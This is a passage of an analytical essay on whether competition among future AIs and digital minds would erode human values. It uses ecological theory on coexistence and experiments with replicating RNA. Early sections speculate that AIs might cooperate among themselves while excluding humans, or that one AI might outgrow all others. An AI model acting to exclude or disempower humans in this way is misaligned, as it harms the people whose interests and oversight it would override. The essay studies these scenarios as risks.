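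The main defence against locusts would be to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them from becoming powerful. Bostrom doubts that prevention could be reliable. Uploads could check their copies for errors, but dangerous preferences might still develop through learning, enhancement or new combinations of mental parts. Some people alive today would also give up leisure and copy themselves as often as possible, and he sees no ethical way to remove them from the population. A society that banned all experimentation and enhancement might avoid new variants, but he thinks such a static society would be undesirable in itself.

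### Can cooperative values pay for themselves?

The loss-of-values argument assumes that the values people care about are a burden. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), disputes this. He accepts that future AIs may face competition as harsh as that among bacteria or plankton, but observes that plankton have stayed diverse and no super-organism has replaced them all. He gives four reasons:

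- Returns usually diminish, so each further improvement in an ability gains its owner less.
- Every organism has a limited energy budget. What it spends on speed it can't spend on armour, which leaves room for specialists.
- The presence of one species creates niches for others. Trees, for example, provide food and shelter for insects.
- Selection is often frequency-dependent, because other types gain by specialising against whichever type is common. Millidge compares it to weaker powers uniting against a would-be conqueror.

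These four reasons suggest there would be many designs and strategies, but they don't show that anyone would value art or friendship. All four would hold in a world with a thousand specialised kinds of joyless worker. Millidge acknowledges that plankton presumably have no values, so he offers a separate argument about where human values came from.

Cooperation, he argues, is a powerful competitive strategy. A group that works together can defeat any individual around it, but it has to deal with members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. Many human feelings help groups cooperate. Affection leads people to help one another in hard times, and anger motivates them to punish cheats. Even envy can be useful, because it discourages the extreme inequality that would allow one member to ignore the rest. Play and curiosity encourage exploration, which any learner needs.

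Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as kindness, duty and justice. Millidge counts liberalism among these ideas. It lets people with different beliefs trade and work together instead of fighting, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He suggests that AI societies might arrive at similar ideas for similar reasons. He also thinks that slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, mostly produces random drift. Alexander fears that removing slack will remove values, but Millidge thinks competition produced the cooperative ones.

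A standard game shows why cooperation needs particular conditions. Two agents meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5. In a single meeting, cheating always earns more. Suppose that after each meeting they meet again with probability *d*, and that a victim of cheating never cooperates with the cheater again. Steady cooperation then earns 3/(1−*d*) on average, while cheating at once earns 5+*d*/(1−*d*), so cooperation is better when *d* is above one half. If one agent can destroy the other, there may be no next meeting, and the reason to cooperate disappears.

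Millidge's own list of conditions is longer, and he is unsure whether AIs would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperative values | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One AI might become stronger than all the others together |
| Mutual gains | Working together pays better than fighting | AIs with one narrow goal each would have less to trade |
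| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to deter cheats | AIs that could read each other's thoughts might have no need of deterrence |
| Memory and reputation | Agents can reward or punish past behaviour | AIs would probably remember better than humans |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate and make plans | AIs might share internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on general rules, such as not stealing | AIs might calculate afresh whether each betrayal would pay |

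An agent stronger than any other single agent would still face these constraints, because the others could combine. Merging would be a bigger change, since the theory of cooperation assumes separate agents. Overall, Millidge expects AIs to cooperate more easily than humans do.

One objection from readers of the transcript was that AIs could cooperate with each other and exclude humans. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Hendrycks uses an analogy to explain why AIs might not need human partners. A jury usually judges better than one expert, but adding toddlers to a jury of adults wouldn't improve it. Another reader pointed to how humans, who cooperate well among themselves, have treated other species.

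Another objection is that useful cooperation isn't the same as friendship. People quickly drop a habit that stops serving them, as when they switch to a better appointment calendar. An agent that was kind only because kindness was useful would abandon its friends just as easily once betrayal was more useful. Human friendship is sturdier because evolution made people care about their friends for their own sake, and the objector sees no reason to expect competition among AIs to do the same. The objector also argues that a sufficiently strategic AI wouldn't need a drive towards curiosity or play, because it could work out when exploring was worthwhile.

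One reader also thought that evolution could have produced cooperation in many ways, and that other social, tool-using animals might have had instincts very different from human ones. The values that emerged among AIs might therefore be cooperative and still leave out much of what humans care about.

The broadest objection was that no natural force systematically produces goodness. Millidge largely agreed, but replied that competition can produce it and did so in human evolution. He added that cooperation may be a common outcome, though it need not include humans or involve feelings that humans would recognise as good. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that human values will survive. It is still a real objection to the premise that valuable traits make their owners less competitive, because some of those traits clearly helped their owners to compete.

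Human evolution is also a biased example, because the people who judge the process are its products. Carlsmith illustrates this with a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it and then wonders whether to create a big fish. The process has gone well so far for the middle-sized fish, but it would be foolish to let it continue. Bostrom adds that even if intelligent life hardly ever arose, every observer would still look back on a history in which it had.

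### Does selection stop once everything is claimed?

The spender in the first example loses ground only while wealth can grow, so its losses might end once every star had an owner. The ForeCast interviewer suggests that the winner of a contest for the universe could then relax and reflect on what is good. Carlsmith accepts that competition might end in this way. It would then matter how far selection had gone by that point, and whether any agents that still cared about goodness were left.

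But selection can continue without growth. The faster program took over a server that was full from the start, because deletions kept freeing places. A full universe would resemble that server if owners died, lost their holdings to thieves or had to compete to replace worn-out equipment.

Selection could continue even through peaceful trade. Blume and Easley's formula applies to an economy with a fixed ceiling on total resources. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility and the same beliefs begin with equal consumption, but have annual discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95. After 500 years, the more patient one consumes about 188 times as much as the other. The less patient investor loses its share by repeatedly selling part of its future income to consume more now. It would keep its share only if it chose not to sell or if some rule prevented the sales.

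Secure ownership would therefore protect only values that their owners kept and continued to fund. Bostrom expects problems with both keeping and funding them. Eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have descendants with different ones, and the type would dwindle unless equally many agents changed in the other direction. The survival of eudaemonic agents may also be a public good, like those in Forethought's model, so each person who wants it could leave the others to pay.

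A group could tax or ban the most ruthless ways of competing among its own members, but Bostrom argues that selection would then reappear between groups. A country that subsidised art at the expense of output would lose ground to one that did not, and anticipating this, it might cut the subsidy long before it was in real danger. He sees one way some eudaemonic agents could survive a general war for resources. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, so those who bargained their way onto the winning side early could remain secure afterwards.

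Carlsmith says the most pessimistic people think variation and selection occur at so many levels that stopping them would take a "fractal totalitarianism". He doesn't think all competition would have to stop, since societies already permit some kinds and forbid others. A bargain that gave everyone a share of the future might be enough, but it would need commitments that lasted through enormous technological change, and he doubts people should take these for granted.

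The outcome would also depend on when such a bargain took effect. If it froze the two agents' shares in the first example after fifty years, the spender would keep 39% of their combined wealth. If it froze them after five hundred years, the spender would keep 1%.

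## When can competing species coexist?

Ecologists have worked on this question since the 1920s, when Vito Volterra and others wrote equations for species that eat the same food. In those equations, a species with any advantage over its rival eventually drives it out. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause described some of the first careful tests of this result in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934).

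### Gause's test tubes

Gause put equal numbers of *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, two single-celled animals, into small tubes of salt solution. Every day he replaced the liquid, added a fixed ration of bacteria as food, and removed a tenth of the animals to count them.

In one series both species grew for about five days, until they were eating the whole ration. Gause confirmed this from their volumes, which were 65 units for *P. aurelia* and 25 for *P. caudatum*. Each unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so together they were eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would. *P. aurelia* grown alone on the same ration had levelled off at 105.

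From then on, the only room for growth was the tenth that he removed each day. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced more than it had lost, and *P. caudatum* gradually died out. The full server in the earlier example worked the same way, with random deletions in place of Gause's daily sample.

But the winner depended on the conditions. The bacteria that Gause used as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. In later experiments without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* was better at tolerating waste. *P. caudatum* therefore had the advantage when quick feeding mattered most, and *P. aurelia* when waste built up.

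*P. caudatum* could also share a tube indefinitely with a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure of Gause's results, shows both surviving together. *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast, while the other two species ate mainly floating bacteria.

### What the exclusion principle claims

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the idea in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". The principle applies to populations that don't interbreed and that share the same place and niche, even if their growth rates differ only slightly. He added that no two growth rates are ever exactly equal, so one population will always grow faster.

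To illustrate this, Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% a year and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half from each account. The depositor with the better rate eventually has all the money, but if they start with equal deposits, reaching even 99% takes about 47,000 years. The principle describes the eventual outcome, which may take a long time to reach.

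Hardin also thought that no experiment could prove or refute the principle on its own. If two similar species persist together, a believer will conclude that they differ in some unnoticed way and look for the difference. He compared this to Newton's first law, under which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody has ever seen a body free of all forces, so physicists test the law only as part of a larger theory. Likewise, the principle cannot be used to predict how often only one species survives in nature. It is useful mainly because it implies that every case of coexistence has an explanation.

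Hardin also applied the competitive exclusion principle to business, arguing that unrestricted competition ends in monopoly. Simha et al. (2022) point out that he had justified the principle partly with conventional economics. Citing it as independent biological evidence about markets is therefore circular. The mathematics can still carry over from ecology wherever its assumptions hold.

### The type that can live on least

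Suppose microbes live in a stirred tank. Fresh nutrient flows in steadily, and liquid drains out at the same rate, carrying some of the microbes with it. If *N* is the size of a population and *R* is the concentration of nutrient in the tank, a standard model of its growth is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(\frac{\mu R}{K+R} - m\right)$$

Here *μ* is the fastest rate at which the type can grow, *K* is the concentration at which it grows at half that rate, and *m* is the rate at which it is lost from the tank. The population holds steady when growth equals loss, so that *μR* = *m*(*K* + *R*). Solving for *R* gives

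$$R^* = \frac{mK}{\mu - m}$$

Above this concentration the population grows and uses up more nutrient, and below it the population shrinks. A type growing alone therefore brings the nutrient to its own *R*\*. A rival that can survive on less will still grow at that level and will lower the concentration until the first type dies out, so the type with the lowest *R*\* wins. The American ecologist David Tilman (1980) helped build a general theory of competition on this idea.

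Suppose type A grows quickly, with *μ* = 1.0 and *K* = 1, and type B grows more slowly but needs less of the resource, with *μ* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.2.

| Loss rate *m* | *R*\* of A | *R*\* of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 2.20 | A |

At a loss rate of 0.3, A alone would leave the nutrient at 0.43. B grows at a rate of 0.41 at that level, faster than it is lost, so it spreads. B then lowers the nutrient to 0.20, where A grows at a rate of only 0.17 and dies out. At a loss rate of 0.55, few microbes remain to eat the nutrient, so it stays plentiful and A outcompetes B by growing faster. Only one type survives in each tank, but which one depends on the loss rate.

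This reversal also happens in real organisms. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes experiments with two algae that both need silicate, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*. The researchers measured how each species grew at different silicate levels and correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. At 20°C their silicate needs were not measurably different, yet *Synedra* won whatever the starting numbers.

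The model is less exact in other cases. In the example above, the winner changes at a loss rate of 0.5 regardless of nutrient supply. But in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition*, Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues found that the switching point between a cyanobacterium and a green alga moved when they changed the ammonium supply. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) describe the *R*\* rule as experimentally confirmed, but also cite work that questions this.

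### How many species can a place hold?

Several species may survive together when there are several nutrients. In a steady state, each species must grow exactly as fast as it dies, which gives one equation per species. The unknowns are the levels of the limiting factors, meaning anything that holds growth back, such as a nutrient, a waste product or a predator. Three species that depend on two nutrients could coexist only by coincidence, because two nutrient levels would have to satisfy three separate equations.

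Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, explain why even an exact tie between competitors would not last. Types A and B tie at a loss rate of 0.5, where any mixture of them can persist. But if the loss rate drifts to 0.49, B takes over, and if it drifts to 0.51, A does. Armstrong and McGehee proved more generally that *n* species cannot stably coexist at fixed population sizes on fewer than *n* limiting factors. This is only an upper limit, so two nutrients allow for two species but don't guarantee that both will survive.

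This limit applies at fixed population sizes and can fail when populations fluctuate. But Armstrong and McGehee found that if all the species depend on a single resource that does not reproduce, the system settles down and only the species with the lowest requirement for it survives. Their examples of such a resource include a chemical nutrient and living space, which becomes available again when its occupant dies.

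### Niche overlap and average fitness

Counting limiting factors can show when coexistence is impossible, but not whether two particular species will coexist. In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, Peter Chesson uses two quantities to answer that question. Niche overlap, *ρ*, runs from 0 for species that use entirely different resources to 1 for species that use the same resources in the same proportions. Average fitness, *κ*, describes how well a whole species is adapted to a place. In his main model, it is the amount of resource a species can gather beyond its basic needs, divided by how sensitive its growth is to shortages. This differs from the growth rate that "fitness" means elsewhere, since it ranks competitors but does not by itself determine which survive.

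Suppose species *i* is rare and species *j* has filled the available space. The prospects of *i* depend on how much each member of *j* holds back *i*, written $\alpha_{ij}$, compared with how much it holds back its own species, written $\alpha_{jj}$. When the population of *j* is steady, its members limit one another just enough to stop growth. If they limit *i* less than that, *i* increases. Chesson's model gives

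$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{jj}} = \rho\,\frac{\kappa_j}{\kappa_i}$$

Species *i* can increase from rarity if this ratio is below 1. For two species to coexist, the condition must hold whichever of them is rare, which means that

$$\rho < \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

If the overlap *ρ* is 0.8, the fitness ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 for the species to coexist. Suppose species 1 is 1.2 times as fit as species 2. When species 2 is rare, the ratio of competition is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so species 2 grows at 4% of the rate it would without competitors. If species 1 were 1.3 times as fit, the ratio would be 1.04 and species 2 would die out. If the overlap were 0.5, species 2 could survive against a rival almost twice as fit.

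In Chesson's theory, therefore, species coexist more easily if they have similar average fitness, but less easily if they have similar needs. Species with identical needs (*ρ* = 1) can still last a long time together if their fitnesses are closely matched, but nothing protects them. Even if their fitnesses are equal, their numbers drift at random until one species is lost. Ecologists who defend "neutral theory" explain some diverse communities by this drift, with new species and immigrants replacing those that disappear.

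In a large population this drift is extremely slow. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1961) considered a species with a billion cells in a small lake, whose numbers were neither rising nor falling on average. Its chance of random extinction would reach 1% only after about 220 million generations. Even a small, consistent disadvantage would remove it far sooner.

### The paradox of the plankton

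Hutchinson's main subject was a case in which exclusion seems to fail. Dozens of species of microscopic algae can live in a small volume of open water. Almost all need light, carbon dioxide and the same few minerals, and in summer these minerals are so scarce that competition should be severe. The water is also constantly stirred. If the exclusion principle applied, one species should have replaced the rest.

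Hutchinson looked for the assumption that was wrong. Differences in light between depths were unlikely to help species coexist much, because turbulence carries cells up and down. Some algae need vitamins that others release, so a strong competitor might depend on a weaker one and be unable to replace it. Predators might also limit one competitor enough for another to survive. Hutchinson thought such relationships could support some diversity, but doubted that they could explain the coexistence of tens of species.

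Some lake algae that appear in open water spend much of the year in the mud or near the shore, where conditions are more varied. If these algae recolonised the open water every year, they could keep appearing there without being able to persist. Hutchinson thought this could remove much of the paradox for lakes, but not for the ocean.

His main explanation was that the competition never finishes. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time it takes for conditions to change. In a laboratory, conditions stay constant long enough for one species to win. Birds and mammals breed so slowly that many seasons pass before one species replaces another, so the winner must cope with the whole range of seasons. Plankton breed over days or weeks, so the two times are similar, and the season may change before the leading species has eliminated the others.

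### When do changing conditions protect a rare species?

Changes of season can postpone the losing species' extinction, but they prevent it only if they give each species an advantage when it is rare. In Chesson's lottery model, changing conditions do this. Imagine a reef with room for 100 fish, 99 of species X and one of species Y. Every year a tenth of the adults die, and each species' young fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. In odd years each Y has ten times as many young as each X, and in even years each X has ten times as many as each Y.

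In an odd year, Y produces 10 of every 109 young fish and fills an average of about 0.92 places out of the ten that are empty, so its numbers rise from 1 to about 1.82. In the next year it gains almost no places, but nine-tenths of its adults survive, leaving about 1.65. Y therefore grows by about 65% every two years while it is rare, and X would do the same if it were the rare species.

Coexistence here requires long-lived adults. If every adult died each year, Y would rise from 1 fish to about 9 in its good year and fall back to 1 in its bad year. With long-lived adults, a rare species makes large gains in good years, when few of its own kind compete for the empty places, and keeps most of those gains through bad years. Seeds in the soil can have the same effect for plants.

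Competitors can also cause fluctuations themselves. Armstrong and McGehee simulated two predators that eat one kind of prey. With steady numbers, the first predator needs a prey population of 100 to survive and the second needs 110, so the first should win. But the first predator repeatedly eats too many prey, declines, and lets the prey recover. On average, these cycles leave more than 110 prey, which is enough for the second predator to invade. The second predator alone would hold the prey at 110, which is enough for the first to invade, so both survive on one resource.

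Two predators can coexist on one cycling prey population because the prey reproduce and one predator's appetite is limited, so it gains little from a glut of prey. If the two competed for a nutrient or a fixed amount of space instead, they could not produce such cycles, and the one with the lower requirement would win.

### Trade-offs and large communities

Type A grows faster when food is plentiful and type B survives better when food is scarce, so neither is best everywhere. This trade-off does not make them coexist in a single steady tank, where the type better suited to the tank's conditions wins.

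Some theorists have found that a trade-off can support many species even in one tank. Suppose there are two nutrients, and every species can make the same total quantity of enzymes, the proteins it uses to process food. Species differ only in how they divide this total between the nutrients. Whenever one nutrient gives a better return, the species that specialise in it multiply and deplete it. If the specialists are varied enough, the two nutrients end up giving the same return per unit of enzyme. A species' growth then no longer depends on how it divides its enzymes, so any number of species can persist.

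But this is a tie like the one between A and B, with more species. If one species could make 1% more enzyme than the others with no other disadvantage, it would grow 1% faster than species that divided their budgets in the same proportions, and would start to replace them. The model explains how a hard limit shared by every species can preserve variety, but gives no reason to expect variety where some competitors can escape the limit.

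Laboratory experiments suggest that organisms often create the extra limiting factors themselves. In *Emergent Simplicity in Microbial Community Assembly* (2018), Joshua Goldford and colleagues grew bacteria from soil and plants in hundreds of small cultures, each with a single carbon source. Several species usually survived together, partly because some lived on the waste of others. Cultures with the same carbon source often contained different species but similar proportions of the major bacterial families.

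Whether competing species can all coexist depends on how many there are and how strongly they interact. Jiliang Hu and colleagues, in *Emergent Phases of Ecological Diversity and Dynamics Mapped in Microcosms* (2022), built communities from up to 48 bacterial species and varied how strongly the species affected one another. With few species and weak interactions, all of them survived at steady numbers. As either the number of species or the strength of interaction increased, some species died out, and with further increases, the survivors' numbers kept fluctuating. Models of large communities with random interactions had predicted this sequence. Under the same conditions, the fluctuating communities were more diverse than the stable ones, so a community can keep many species without their numbers settling.

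These experiments start with existing species and mostly leave out evolution, which can also produce new types that live on others' waste.

### Predators that follow the commonest type

A predator can let a weaker competitor survive, but whether the two competitors then coexist depends on how the predator behaves. Suppose the loss rate is 0.3, at which B normally replaces A. A predator that kills B at a constant extra rate of 0.15 raises B's loss rate to 0.45 and its *R*\* to 0.6. A's *R*\* is only 0.43, so A now drives B out, and the tank still ends up with one type.

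Now suppose that the predator multiplies when B is common and declines when B is rare. As B spreads, its extra loss rate rises to about 0.11. This raises B's *R*\* to 0.43, the same as A's, and if the nutrient supply is large enough, some is left for A. Like the scanner in the server example, the predator holds B back when it is common and lets it recover when it is rare. A and B now have two limiting factors, the nutrient and the predator, so their coexistence is consistent with the limit that Armstrong and McGehee proved.

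Chesson makes the same distinction. A predator that kills more of the dominant species brings the species closer in average fitness, which may let them coexist if their niches already differ enough. A specialised predator whose numbers follow those of its prey adds a niche difference, because each prey species then harms itself by feeding its own enemy. Having different predators can therefore separate two species' niches, just as eating different foods can.

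### Rock, paper, scissors

Three types can also protect one another by beating each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain makes a poison called colicin, one is resistant to it, and one is sensitive. The poisonous strain kills the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the poisonous one because making poison slows growth even more.

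Each of the three strains has a rival that beats it. In a shaken flask, the poisonous strain killed off the sensitive one, and the resistant strain then outgrew the poisonous one, leaving only the resistant strain. All three strains persisted throughout the experiment on the surface of a plate, where cells competed and spread only among their neighbours.

Kerr and colleagues also grew the strains on plates but mixed the cells each time they moved them to a fresh plate. Diversity collapsed again, so a solid surface alone was not enough to preserve it. On the undisturbed plates, the strains formed patches that moved as one strain replaced another. A patch of poisonous cells could expand into sensitive cells on one side while resistant cells replaced it on the other, and each strain touched only some of the cells it could replace at any one time.

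Armstrong and McGehee discuss a non-spatial model of three such competitors in which each species recovers whenever it is rare. Even so, the swings in their numbers grow until each species repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to extinction. A real population that small would probably die out by chance. The ability to increase when rare is a reliable test of coexistence in simple models of two competitors, but with three or more, one may die out even if every species has this ability. Lasting coexistence also requires their numbers to stay well above zero.

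Distance can protect diversity even without a circle of this kind. *The growth of pure and simple microbial competitors* analyses two microbes that compete for food in a liquid flowing through a tube. Food is more plentiful near the inlet, so different stretches can suit different microbes. Both can persist in a steady state if there is only a little mixing along the tube. Tilman recalls that his theory had a similar consequence on a larger scale, allowing an unlimited number of species to coexist in a habitat whose resources varied from place to place.

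### What plankton say about a digital market

Millidge is right that plankton are diverse, but he also says of the ocean that "There's really no niches". The models above imply that an ocean with only one niche and constant conditions should contain one species, or several slowly drifting towards one. Hutchinson inferred from the diversity of plankton that something in the ocean must break the models' assumptions, such as changing seasons, predators or the exchange of vitamins.

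Millidge's own explanations, such as species that create niches for others, also depend on the ocean offering more than one way to live. Plankton are therefore good evidence that diversity can survive fierce competition in a place that looks uniform, but poor evidence that competition itself produces diversity, because Gause's tubes had plenty of competition and ended up with one species. The question for a digital economy is whether it would offer many ways to live, like the ocean, or only one, like the tubes.

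Imagine one market in which programs compete to do the same kind of work on the same kind of processor, and any program can reach any customer at once. It would lack several of the things that protect diversity in nature:

- **Distance.** A better program could replace its rivals everywhere at the same time, as in Kerr's flask, and a circle of programs that beat one another could collapse.
- **A resource that reproduces.** A processor is either occupied or free, like living space in Armstrong and McGehee's account. It doesn't multiply when programs leave it alone, so it could not support two competitors through cycles of the predator and prey kind.
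- **Slow replacement.** A type that falls behind by 1% per generation goes from half of the population to 1% in about 460 generations. That takes more than 11,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but 19 days if it lasts an hour. Seasonal changes in demand would usually come too late to save the loser.

Old versions might survive in storage, as seeds do in soil, but only if somebody kept them and ran them again when conditions suited them.

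Even without distance or slow breeding, a program could survive against a somewhat better rival if, in Chesson's terms, the two overlapped less. Customers with different needs would create separate niches if no program could serve them all equally well. Some programs could live on the output of others, like the bacteria in Goldford's cultures. Attackers who concentrated on the most widely used software would act like a predator that switches to the most common prey, unless the dominant program could be repaired faster than they found new weaknesses.

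Barriers such as national rules about which software may run where would also restore some of the separation that protected the bacteria on Kerr's plates, by splitting one market into several. But a program that could cross all the barriers would be limited only by the protections within each market.

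## What happens when simple replicators compete in a test tube or a computer?

Bacteria and plankton differ in so many ways that ecologists often can't tell which difference allows them to coexist. Replicating molecules and short programs are so much simpler that experimenters can list nearly everything they compete for. The fastest go through hundreds of generations in a day.

### Selection for copying speed alone

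Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are on a single molecule of RNA, a chain of units called nucleotides, and an enzyme called a replicase copies the chain. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, mixed this RNA with purified replicase and nucleotides. They wanted to know what would happen to the molecules "if the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply".

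The researchers let the RNA copy in the first tube for 20 minutes, then moved 8% of the liquid to a fresh tube, where copying started again. They made 74 transfers this way. Molecules that finished copying sooner left more copies in each sample. As the RNA multiplied faster, the researchers shortened the incubation to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, so that the quickest copiers kept their advantage. Copying took less than 14 hours in total.

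After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, the tubes contained no detectable RNA of the original size. The main product at the end had lost 83% of the genome. New RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was shorter, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. Shortness alone accounts for a factor of about six in that increase. Mills and colleagues inferred that the molecule had also become better at engaging the enzyme.

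Mills and colleagues estimated that this molecule, popularly called "Spiegelman's Monster," weighed about 170,000 daltons, or a little over 500 nucleotides. A 1969 follow-up paper from the same laboratory gave its length as 550 nucleotides, down from 3,600, and the US National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* gives 470, down from 3,300. The full genome is now known to be 4,217 nucleotides long, according to *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*, so the true loss may have been nearer 87%. Popular accounts often say instead that the molecule shrank from 4,500 nucleotides to 218, a loss of 95%, but the figure of 218 probably belongs to a smaller RNA that Spiegelman's group described in the early 1970s.

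Selection removed almost everything that didn't speed up copying, which seems to fit the pessimists' prediction. The discarded genes included the one for the virus's own part of the replicase, which a virus needs in a living cell. In the tubes, the researchers supplied 40 micrograms of finished enzyme at every transfer, so the gene only made the molecule longer and slower to copy. The short RNA was fitter than its ancestor only where the enzyme was supplied, and it could not have copied itself without it.

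### Different conditions, different winners

In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (1969), Levisohn and Spiegelman asked whether selection could produce anything other than ever shorter and faster molecules. They cut the supply of CTP, one of the four nucleotides, first to a fiftieth and then to a hundredth of the usual amount. After ten transfers at the first level and 40 at the second, they isolated a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes in the scarcest mixture, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant from the standard mixture. If both could grow freely for an hour from equal numbers, the better-adapted variant would end up about 390,000 times as common.

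When ATP, another nucleotide, was scarce, selection favoured a variant that doubled three times as fast as its parent. From this variant, the researchers then selected one resistant to tubercidin triphosphate, a chemical that resembles ATP and slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2 minutes, while its parent took 4.1 minutes. None of these adaptations changed the molecule's length much.

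Fitness therefore depended on the mixture, as it did for Gause's *Paramecium*. But varied conditions preserve different types only if each type does worse than another under some of them, so they would not necessarily have preserved all these variants. The variant selected for scarce CTP also grew faster than the standard one when any other nucleotide was scarce, and even when none was, so it would have replaced the standard variant in every mixture that Levisohn and Spiegelman compared. Likewise, the resistant variant grew no measurably slower than its parent without the chemical, as both doubled every minute.

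Levisohn and Spiegelman also reported a small case of convergence. They selected for growth on scarce CTP twice, starting once from the full viral RNA and once from a variant that was already short, and the resulting molecules had indistinguishable properties. The researchers thought the full RNA had probably passed through the same short form on the way, so the two histories may have differed less than their starting points suggest.

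### How growth depends on numbers

In these experiments, twice as many RNA molecules made twice as many copies, as long as the tube had enzyme to spare. Some replicators grow differently. If *x* is the amount of one type, a simple equation for its growth is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^p - \varphi x$$

Here *k* is the type's copying speed, and *φ* is the dilution rate, which is the same for every type. The model adjusts *φ* to keep the total amount constant. The exponent *p* describes how much a type's output depends on the amount already present. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate per molecule, $kx^{p-1} - \varphi$. As a type becomes more common, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays the same if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

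If *p* is below 1, each type grows fastest when it is rare, so all of them persist. Two types stop gaining on each other when their growth rates per molecule are equal, which happens when

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

A type that copies twice as fast as another ends up four times as common when *p* = 1/2 and about a thousand times as common when *p* = 0.9. At *p* = 0.9, the slower type would therefore survive only in a large population.

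If *p* is 1, the ratio between the two types grows exponentially and the faster type wins, as in the example of the full server. If *p* is above 1, as can happen when molecules have to meet others of their own type to copy, a slower type can win if it starts out common enough. At *p* = 2, for example, the growth rate per molecule is proportional to *kx*, so a large enough *x* makes up for a smaller *k*.

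| Exponent | Outcome when one type copies twice as fast as the other |
|---|---|
| *p* = 1/2 | The fast type settles at 80% and the slow type at 20%, whatever the starting shares |
| *p* = 1 | The fast type takes over, whatever the starting shares |
| *p* = 2 | The fast type wins only if it starts with more than a third of the total |

In the last case, *p* = 2, it is especially hard for a new variant to invade, because it usually starts as a single copy. In a population of a million, it would have to copy about a million times as fast as the established type. A single type wins, as at *p* = 1, but as with increasing returns, it may be a poor copier that happened to get ahead early.

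### When copies get in each other's way

Real molecules that copy without an enzyme can have a value of *p* near one half. A new strand sticks to its template, and neither can copy again until they separate. Free strands of the same type can also pair up. When most strands are in pairs, the number of free strands is proportional to the square root of the total, so four times as many strands produce only twice as many copies. If strands pair only with their own type, each type mostly limits itself, which is the condition for coexistence in Chesson's theory.

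Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, simulated ten types of short strand in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Most types survived when the population was large and the types copied at similar speeds. The growth equation may explain why. In the simulations with the widest range of speeds, the types' copying rates were evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.095. At *p* = 1/2, each type's share is proportional to the square of its speed, so the slowest should make up one molecule in 1,330. In a population of 1,000 that is less than one molecule, so the type will soon die out by chance. In a population of 100,000 it is about 75 molecules.

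The equation also has a flaw. At *p* = 1/2, the growth rate per molecule rises without limit as a type becomes rare, so nothing can ever die out. Biologists have called this "survival of everybody". A real strand can copy only so fast, even with no others of its type nearby. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, therefore modelled free and paired strands separately. Pairs come apart at a rate *b*, and free strands copy at a rate *c* multiplied by the concentration *r* of building blocks. A type that is so rare that its free strands hardly ever meet then grows at the rate

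$$\lambda = \frac{\sqrt{(b+cr)^2 + 4bcr} - (b+cr)}{2}$$

A self-limiting type can never grow faster than *λ*, so it survives only if *λ* is greater than the rate at which dilution removes every type in the established community. Successful newcomers usually raise the dilution rate, because more copying requires more dilution to keep the total constant. Each arrival can therefore push out the types with the lowest *λ*, which limits the number of types.

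Coexistence is even more fragile if one type's free strands never pair up. This type grows exponentially in the long run because crowding doesn't slow it down. At most one such type can persist in a steady state, and it sets the dilution rate to its own *λ*. In an example with ten types, Kovács and colleagues gave this property to one with a *λ* of 2.0. The four types with a lower *λ* could not survive beside it. The five with a higher *λ* could, but each stayed at a fixed concentration. When the researchers raised the total concentration, only the exponential type increased.

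The exponential type could therefore dominate, even though each survivor, when rare, grew faster than it did. Random fluctuations might then eliminate the others. Independent copies of a program running on separate machines would be more like this type than like sticky strands, since one copy need not obstruct another until they run short of processors or customers.

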